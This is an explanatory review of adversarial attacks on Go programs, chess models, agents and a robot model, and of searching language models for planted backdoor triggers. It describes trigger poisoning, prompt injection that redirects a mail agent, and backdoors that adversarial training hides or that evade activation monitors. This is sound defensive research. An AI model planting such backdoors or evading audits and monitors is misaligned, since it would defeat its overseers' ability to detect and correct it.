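The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific error. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups.

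People could also use the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since used the strategy to beat several more Go programs. The computer adversary was less effective against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

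These results show that adversarial attacks do not require small changes to an input. Every move was a whole stone on a legal point, and the attacker used gradients only to train its own network. The results also show that weaknesses can go unnoticed in ordinary use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

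The Go attack is less informative about whether an attacker could change a system's goal. KataGo still chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, and the estimates were wrong. The attack shows that rare failures can survive extensive training and use, but not that some input could make a model pursue a different goal.

### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training or a different kind of network could remove the weakness. They judged a program's robustness by whether it avoids game-losing blunders that people would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to beat it, and whether more search overcomes its weaknesses. They did not require a robust program to win every game, because no practical program plays perfect Go.

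The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start some self-play games from hand-made positions in which an attack on a ring was under way. KataGo's training had included such games since December 2022, at first as 0.08% of the total. The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training, which alternated between training the Go program and training the adversary. In the third, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer was a weaker player, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

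All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same experiments.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
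| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary take two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. Most of the other reliably effective attacks were new versions of the ring. People could barely tell some of these versions apart and could defend against all of them about equally well. However, each hardened program learned to handle the versions it had encountered and still lost to others.

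The defences did make attacks take more computation or work less reliably. The separate adversary in the table used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it almost stopped winning when that program searched more deeply. Defending against any fixed adversary also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the Go program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find the attacks with less computation.

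The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight of this experiment did poorly against the programs they were trained to beat. A tester who stopped after one of those rounds could have wrongly concluded that the program was now robust. But the final adversary beat every program from the earlier rounds, even when those programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

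The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter an attack on a large ring. None of their experiments tests this directly.

### Chess models that make illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a much simpler search to attack small language models that had learned chess only from written sequences of moves. The attacker plays white and makes only legal moves, and an attack succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move.

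For each legal move, the attacker runs the model and records the highest probability it gives to any illegal reply. The attacker then plays the move for which this probability is largest. The search looks only one reply ahead and needs the model's output probabilities, but no gradients or training.

All 24 models played illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game against the strongest attack. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time. One of the most resistant models was trained on 16 million human games. The next table shows how often three attackers made it play an illegal move, starting either from openings in its training data or from positions reached by 60 random moves.

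| How the attacker chooses its moves | Familiar openings | After 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | Just under 40% | 86% |
| At random | 11% | 50% |
| Least expected by the model | About 7% | 37% |

The third attacker comes from earlier research and aims to take the model into unfamiliar positions. It did worse than random moves, so a tester who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the problem. The starting position mattered as much as the choice of attacker. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good human games stays close to familiar kinds of position and looks sound there, without having learned the rules in a general form.

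These are small models with 86 million weights, and nobody would use them for serious chess. They are useful here because it is clear whether an attack succeeded, and because the attacker's moves are discrete, like text.

### Agents that read web pages and messages

Someone attacking a language-model agent is in much the same position as an opponent in Go. An attacker who owns a web page or sends an email can't edit the agent's inputs directly, but can write something the agent will read.

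Unlike the attack on KataGo, a successful prompt injection changes which task the system carries out. An agent asked to summarise a mailbox might instead forward its contents to a stranger. The agent can fail this way without misjudging anything about the mailbox, because it treats the stranger's text as an instruction.

If an agent reads both a page's text and a screenshot of it, an attacker can use either. An attacker with access to the weights should find it easier to change the pixels of a product photo than to search for tokens, as the experiments on image-reading chat models suggest. Without the weights, the attacker has to make the image on another model and rely on it transferring, and image jailbreaks transferred very poorly between chat models. A written instruction needs no gradient and may work on many agents because they all follow instructions. The continuous input may therefore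 give little advantage to someone attacking a commercial agent.

Measured success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the attacker's method. The suffixes transferred from a small Qwen model rarely worked on recent commercial models, but an adaptive search defeated a model that had resisted nearly every injection in a standard set.

Rando and colleagues say that people still find the worst attacks on language models better than automated methods do, and attribute this partly to text being discrete. In Go, however, an automated search found a weakness that years of human play had missed, and people then learned it from the search's results. Go moves are discrete too, so discreteness can't be the whole explanation. A Go adversary gets a clear reward at the end of each game, while a jailbreak search usually aims at a substitute goal, such as a reply that opens with "Sure". The Go researchers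 also used far more computation, with the ring attack taking the equivalent of over 2,200 days on a single graphics chip. One of the methods used against the 12 defences in the previous section applies the Go approach to text by training a language model to write attacks through reinforcement learning.

### A robot attacked through its camera and its instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, through both inputs. OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm in tasks such as putting a carton of orange juice in a basket. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot failed, both on tasks about spatial relations and on average across four kinds of task.

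| Input attacked | Attack | Spatial tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GCG on the instruction | 74% | 79% |
| Text | Random code after the instruction | 69% | 82% |
| Text | A conflicting order before the instruction | 24% | 41% |
| Image | Patch resembling an object in the scene | 64% | 75% |
| Image | Patch on the robot's arm | 100% | 100% |
| Image | Gaussian noise | 21% | 48% |
| Image | Scattered black and white pixels | 76% | 85% |
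| Both | Joint attack on image and text | 90–100% | 96–100% |

The two patches and GCG are white-box attacks, while the noise and the added text need no access to the model. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of input. One patch did slightly worse than GCG and the other stopped the robot every time, and the crude attacks on each type of input ranged from fairly weak to very strong. The patches are visible objects, so their success is little evidence that imperceptible changes would work.

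These failure rates include runs that would have gone wrong without any attack. Under the mildest attack on the spatial tasks, a form of random noise, the robot failed in 14% of runs, so it probably fails no more often than that without an attack. On the tasks about identifying objects, the lowest failure rate under any attack was 43%, so ordinary failures could account for much more of the total. The spatial column is therefore a better guide to the effect of the attacks.

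In further text attacks, Yan and colleagues changed what the robot was asked to do by replacing "the black bowl" with "the one", or swapping one colour for another. A person given the altered instruction might also pick up the wrong object, so such a failure shows that the robot depends on its instruction, as it should. The random code is a fairer test because it leaves the original instruction intact.

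### One wrong step in a hundred

Discrete actions give an agent some protection at each step. Suppose a mail agent assigns 80% probability to opening a message and 15% to deleting it, and always takes the most likely action. An attack that shifts 10 percentage points from opening to deleting does not change what the agent does. If the agent instead samples its action from these probabilities, the same attack raises the chance of deletion from 15% to 25%. A robot with continuous controls has no such threshold, and Wang and colleagues note that adversaries in simulated robot games can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

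Long tasks work against the agent. If it fails with probability p at each of n steps, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 steps and an 87% chance in 200, the maximum length of the robot's runs. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 steps, the agent would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

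When failures at different steps are not independent, an average failure rate of 1% per step does not determine how many tasks go wrong. In tasks of 100 steps, the share that go wrong could be as low as 1%, if the agent fails at every step of those tasks and never in the others, or as high as 100%, if it fails at exactly one step in every task.

Failures in these games seem to cluster. KataGo misjudged a ring for most of a game, so its bad moves had a common cause. Balogh and Jelasity found something similar when they let their chess models choose at random among the four most likely replies. Their search assumes that the model always plays the most likely reply, yet its success rate against the resistant model rose from just under 40% to about 65%. They conclude that the search finds whole regions where the model is unreliable rather than single mistakes. Part of the rise must come from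 the random choice itself, since the success rate of random opponents also rose, from 11% to 25%.

An early mistake can also affect how likely later ones are. It may lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where the chess model was much less reliable, or it may be harmless and easy to correct on the next step.

For ordinary users, clustering should bring the share of failed tasks below 63%, because many of the failures occur in the same few tasks. Clustering also helps attackers, who need only one way into an unreliable region. Unless the developer changes the model, an attacker can use it every time, as the Go expert did against KataGo.

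## Searching language models for hidden triggers

An attacker needs only one input that works, but an auditor who approves a model has to judge whether any such input exists, including ones that no search has found. The auditor may also be looking for a worse problem than a chatbot giving away dangerous instructions, such as a model that behaves well in every test but acts on aims its developers did not intend once it encounters a certain date, place or phrase. The input pattern that switches on this behaviour is a trigger. If someone planted it on purpose, researchers call the trigger and its behaviour together a backdoor or a trojan.

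Ordinary tests give limited assurance even when there is no trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and that all values of this probability are equally likely beforehand. If the model behaves well for n test steps, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next m steps of use is

m/(m + n + 1)

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives this formula in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). After a million test steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over 1,000 steps of use and 50% over a million. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This assumption fails if the model has a trigger that never appears in the tests, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

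### Conditions that are easy to check and hard to produce

One remedy is adversarial training, in which an adversary, possibly another model, searches for inputs that lead the model being trained to behave unacceptably. Hubinger does not count honest mistakes or failures to do anything interesting as unacceptable.

The adversary may be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behavior. Hubinger gives an example from Paul Christiano, who proposed this line of research. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has publicly identified. A model could behave well until its input contained those primes. The model could check them with one multiplication, but the adversary cannot produce them, even if it understands exactly how the model works. If someone published the primes years later, the model would start to misbehave.

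Hubinger's other examples include a model that misbehaves once the year is 2030. If the model reacted to the number alone, an auditor who thought of this trigger could easily catch it by typing "2030" into a prompt. It would be much harder to fool a model that checked whether hundreds of details, such as news, prices and software versions, were consistent with each other. A model could also misbehave only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. In that case, the adversary could not even show that a triggering input exists.

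Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task. The adversary only has to describe a kind of input, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". If the model would misbehave on some description, the adversary should be able to find one easily. It should also be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on every permitted description, which rules out "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" because no model could pass that test.

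Hubinger allows any description but weights it by how likely it is to apply:

penalty = P(an input in real use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on such an input)

If 1% of inputs came after a certain date and the model misbehaved on 90% of them, the penalty would be 0.9%. Far-fetched descriptions produce small penalties because inputs that match them are so unlikely.

In Hubinger's proposal, an overseer estimates the second probability without running the model on the input. The overseer is built from the model itself, with human help and tools for inspecting the model's internals. It starts out uncertain, and a model passes only if its workings are clear enough to remove that uncertainty. A search that finds nothing is therefore not enough for a model to pass. But a harmless model also fails if its internals are unreadable. Hubinger concludes that the proposal has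 little chance of working without much better tools for understanding models.

### Finding some trigger or the planted one

Researchers measure how well searches work by planting triggers themselves, so that, as in the earlier tests with brute-forced solutions, they know the right answers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition. The organisers had fine-tuned a language model to output 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. They had the model's weights and up to two days of computation on one high-end graphics chip.

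The organisers gave each entry two scores. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received a submitted trigger. The second, called recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, based on the overlap in short word sequences between each planted trigger and the most similar submission. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table covers the smaller of two models, which has 1.4 billion weights. UAT is a successor to HotFlip that keeps several candidate triggers at once.

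| Search method | Output matches the target | Trigger matches a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target, but it recovered almost none of the planted triggers. According to Maloyan and colleagues, randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall through accidental overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the challenge, also finds that the best recall was barely above chance. It hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

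The successful searches had found accidental triggers, strings that worked even though nobody had planted them. In the practice models, a search that started from a planted trigger could easily find a better string nearby. The organisers partly corrected this for the final round. A search that minimises the loss need not stop at the planted trigger if other strings work better, so a stronger optimiser will not necessarily come closer to it.

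The winning team succeeded nearly every time using the same basic method as the published GCG code, but an auditor who ran that code as published would have found very little. One team found that a search went much faster when it started from a trigger that already worked for another target, even if the two targets had nothing obvious in common. An auditor of a real model may have no known triggers to start from, and Maloyan and colleagues add that the auditor may also lack the list of harmful outputs and the original model.

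Finding a working trigger is also poor evidence that anyone planted one, because GCG had already made untampered chat models output exact strings chosen by the researchers.

### Triggers that work on any request

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest in which the trigger was a universal jailbreak. They trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using people's judgements of which of two replies was safer. Acting as a dishonest annotator, they added a secret word to harmful requests in the training data and marked the more harmful reply as the better one. The trained models refuse harmful requests as usual, but comply when the word is present. They poisoned a quarter of the training data this way to make sure the backdoors were strong.

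For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its replies to any question as harmful as possible. They knew what the trigger did but had no examples. A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. The last column gives the number of entries, out of 12, with an average score below −2, which is lower than random strings scored on any of the models.

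| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry | Entries below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 2 |

One entrant, Krystof Mitka, found the exact trigger planted in model 4, "ILoveAppleJuice". The winning team, TML, found a string for the same model that shared no token with the planted one and led to more harmful replies. A search can therefore outdo a planted trigger, although Rando and colleagues call such triggers a strong upper bound on a model's undesired behaviour.

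The two best entries relied on comparing the five models. All five came from the same base model, and training on a trigger had moved the embeddings of its tokens unusually far. For each model, TML picked the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in all four others. In four of the models, this left 33 to 62 candidates. There are about 3 × 10^22 ways to choose five tokens in order from the full vocabulary, but only about 300 million from 50 candidates. On model 5, Mitka found that "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so he guessed the rest and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark.

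A real auditor will rarely have sibling models that started from the same weights and received different triggers. On model 5, only the two teams that compared such siblings found an effective string. Any of the other ten teams might have judged the model safe.

A trigger is also easier to find when similar inputs set off the same behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker can make the search harder by training the model to behave normally unless the exact trigger is present. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor trained this way, which responds only to "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order.

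Suppose a trigger consists of four words, each a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000. If every correct word made the behaviour slightly more likely, a search could find the words one at a time, with at most 128,000 tests. If only the complete trigger affected the behaviour, there would be about 10^18 sequences to try. Gradients could still help if a partly correct trigger changed the model's output probabilities without changing its reply.

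### What adversarial training leaves behind

Auditors could try to train the behaviour away without finding the exact trigger. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024). They planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write insecure code when a trigger appeared in an otherwise harmless request. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive ordinary fine-tuning, training with human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

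Suppose a model misbehaves after any of 1,000 phrases, and a search can find 990 of them. Training on those 990 might remove the behaviour altogether, or it might leave the other ten as triggers. The same search will find nothing in either case. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs a search that the developer did not use in training.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes test backdoors that help distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it. When the agent recognises a trigger, it writes a fixed phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the harmful task. If the agent still writes the phrase after training but no longer carries out the task, it still recognises the trigger. The triggers include a city named in the system prompt and a block of 65,536 network addresses. A randomly chosen address would fall in this block about once in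 65,536 tries, so an auditor who thought of varying the address could easily test for the trigger by brute force.

### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training does not search for an input at all. It changes the activations at one of the model's intermediate layers and trains the model to behave well despite the change. The objective is

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(h(x) + δ)) ]

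Here h is the part of the network before the chosen layer, g is the part after it, θ is the weights of both, and δ is a change of size at most ε. Like the embedding-based training against jailbreaks described earlier, the method never has to round to tokens, but it applies δ deeper in the network.

In the RSA-2048 example, the search would only have to reproduce the internal state that the model would enter after detecting the two primes, without finding the primes themselves. This could be easy if a single direction in the activations represented "condition met", and hard if the model spread the check over many layers.

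The search may miss the hidden behaviour if ε is small, but a large ε may produce states that no real input could cause. A large enough ε could let the search make any model misbehave, and training against these unrealistic states might damage useful abilities.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version of the method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This version searches for a particular bad behaviour, so the developer has to know which behaviour to look for. In *Position*, Rando and colleagues include latent methods among the defences whose security nobody can formally analyse.

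*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives some evidence that hidden behaviour can be detected and controlled through a model's internal activations. It studies harmless backdoors that make two small models continue English text in French or German. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler features, revealed features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed it, and some could switch on the new language without the trigger.

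Researchers can also monitor a model's activations while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple linear classifiers detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they would nearly always rate a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one. They worked even when their training examples gave no information about the trigger. But a model trained to evade the classifier might not show the same signal. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, an alarm with a 1% false-positive rate would go off falsely about 10,000 times for every real case.

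### Recovering triggers from memory

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. Language models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and looks for memorised examples of the poisoned data. It collects recurring substrings and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with context.

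*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that free generation brings up the poisoned data. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the planted behaviour. The model generated 512 short texts, and only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. Even that question was too neutral in tone to set off the behaviour. The paper's own detection score ranked it second among the 512, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic. The test covered one backdoor, a small sample and only the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the method works less well when the trigger is a theme or tone instead of a fixed phrase.

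### Triggers beyond the reach of any search

Some triggers may be impossible to find in practice. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir published a theoretical study of backdoors that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

An attacker can use a digital signature as a hidden trigger. The attacker keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the model, which misbehaves only if its input contains a valid signature made with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. If each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being valid, a tester who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding a valid signature.

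This argument applies to a tester who can only try inputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Hiding a backdoor from them too is much harder and requires further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve. Maloyan and colleagues say that published work has shown this only for toy models, though they think it might extend to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The result also assumes a skilled attacker who controls the training, so it gives little reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident.

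### The value of a failed search

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on the chance that it would have found a trigger if there was one. Call this chance d, and let π be the probability of a trigger before the search. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(trigger, after a failed search) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a trigger, so that π is 10%. A search that finds 30% of triggers catches 30 of these models and misses 70. Of the 970 models in which it finds nothing, 70 (7.2%) have a trigger. A search that finds 95% of triggers misses 5, so 5 of the 905 models in which it finds nothing (0.55%) have one.

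| Probability before the search | After failure, if d = 0 | If d = 30% | If d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.70% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.2% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 4.8% |

If a trigger is protected by an unforgeable signature, d, the chance that a search finds it, is practically zero, so a failed search leaves the probability that the model has such a trigger practically unchanged. On model 5 in the jailbreak competition, 2 of 12 entries included an effective string. If that rate were used as d, about 17%, a failed search would lower a 10% probability of a trigger only to 8.5%. The 17% is only an illustration, because the teams varied too much in skill and effort.

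Auditors can estimate d by planting triggers in similar models and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate holds only for triggers of the same kind. Suppose the search finds half of the 100 triggers 95% of the time and never finds the other half, which are of a different kind. It would miss 52.5 triggers on average, leaving a 5.5% probability that a model has a trigger when the search finds none. An auditor who had tested the search only on the first kind would report 0.55%, a tenth of the true figure. Even if the search found every trigger of the first kind, the true figure would fall only to 5.3%.

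Repeating a search has the same limitation. If ten independent searches each had a 30% chance of finding an existing trigger and all found nothing, the probability that the model has one would fall from 10% to 0.31%. If all ten tended to miss the same triggers, it could stay at 7.2%, the value after one search. The improved optimisers described earlier raise d, the chance of detection, for triggers that earlier searches missed through bad luck or too little computation, but not necessarily for triggers that give a search no signal to follow.

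False alarms also weaken the evidence from a successful search. If a search found a working string in 99 of the 100 models with a planted trigger and in 810 of the 900 without one, a success would raise the probability that a model had a planted trigger only from 10% to 10.9%. To show that someone planted a trigger, the auditor would need other evidence, such as the shifted embeddings that revealed the triggers in the jailbreak competition.

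### Aims that nobody planted

All these experiments use behaviour that researchers planted deliberately, often by training the model heavily on a fixed phrase. An unintended aim that arose during training might leave no such traces. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a paper on image networks, describes planted trojans as a basic sanity check for tools and notes that real flaws need not resemble them. A tool that fails to find planted triggers probably deserves little trust, but one that finds them may still miss other problems.

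A model with an unintended aim might act on it without an unusual input. It could do so whenever it had a real opportunity, such as access to a payment system, and the text leading up to then could look like ordinary work. Or the aim could slightly influence every answer, which would leave no normal behaviour to compare with the triggered kind. Hubinger also considers a model that has no such aim yet but would develop one if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An auditor who tested only the current model's short replies might have nothing to find.

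Hubinger also describes the possibility of a model that cannot distinguish tests from real use and so misbehaves at random, at a low rate. Because such a model has no trigger, running it many times is a better test than searching for one, provided the auditor can recognise the misbehaviour.
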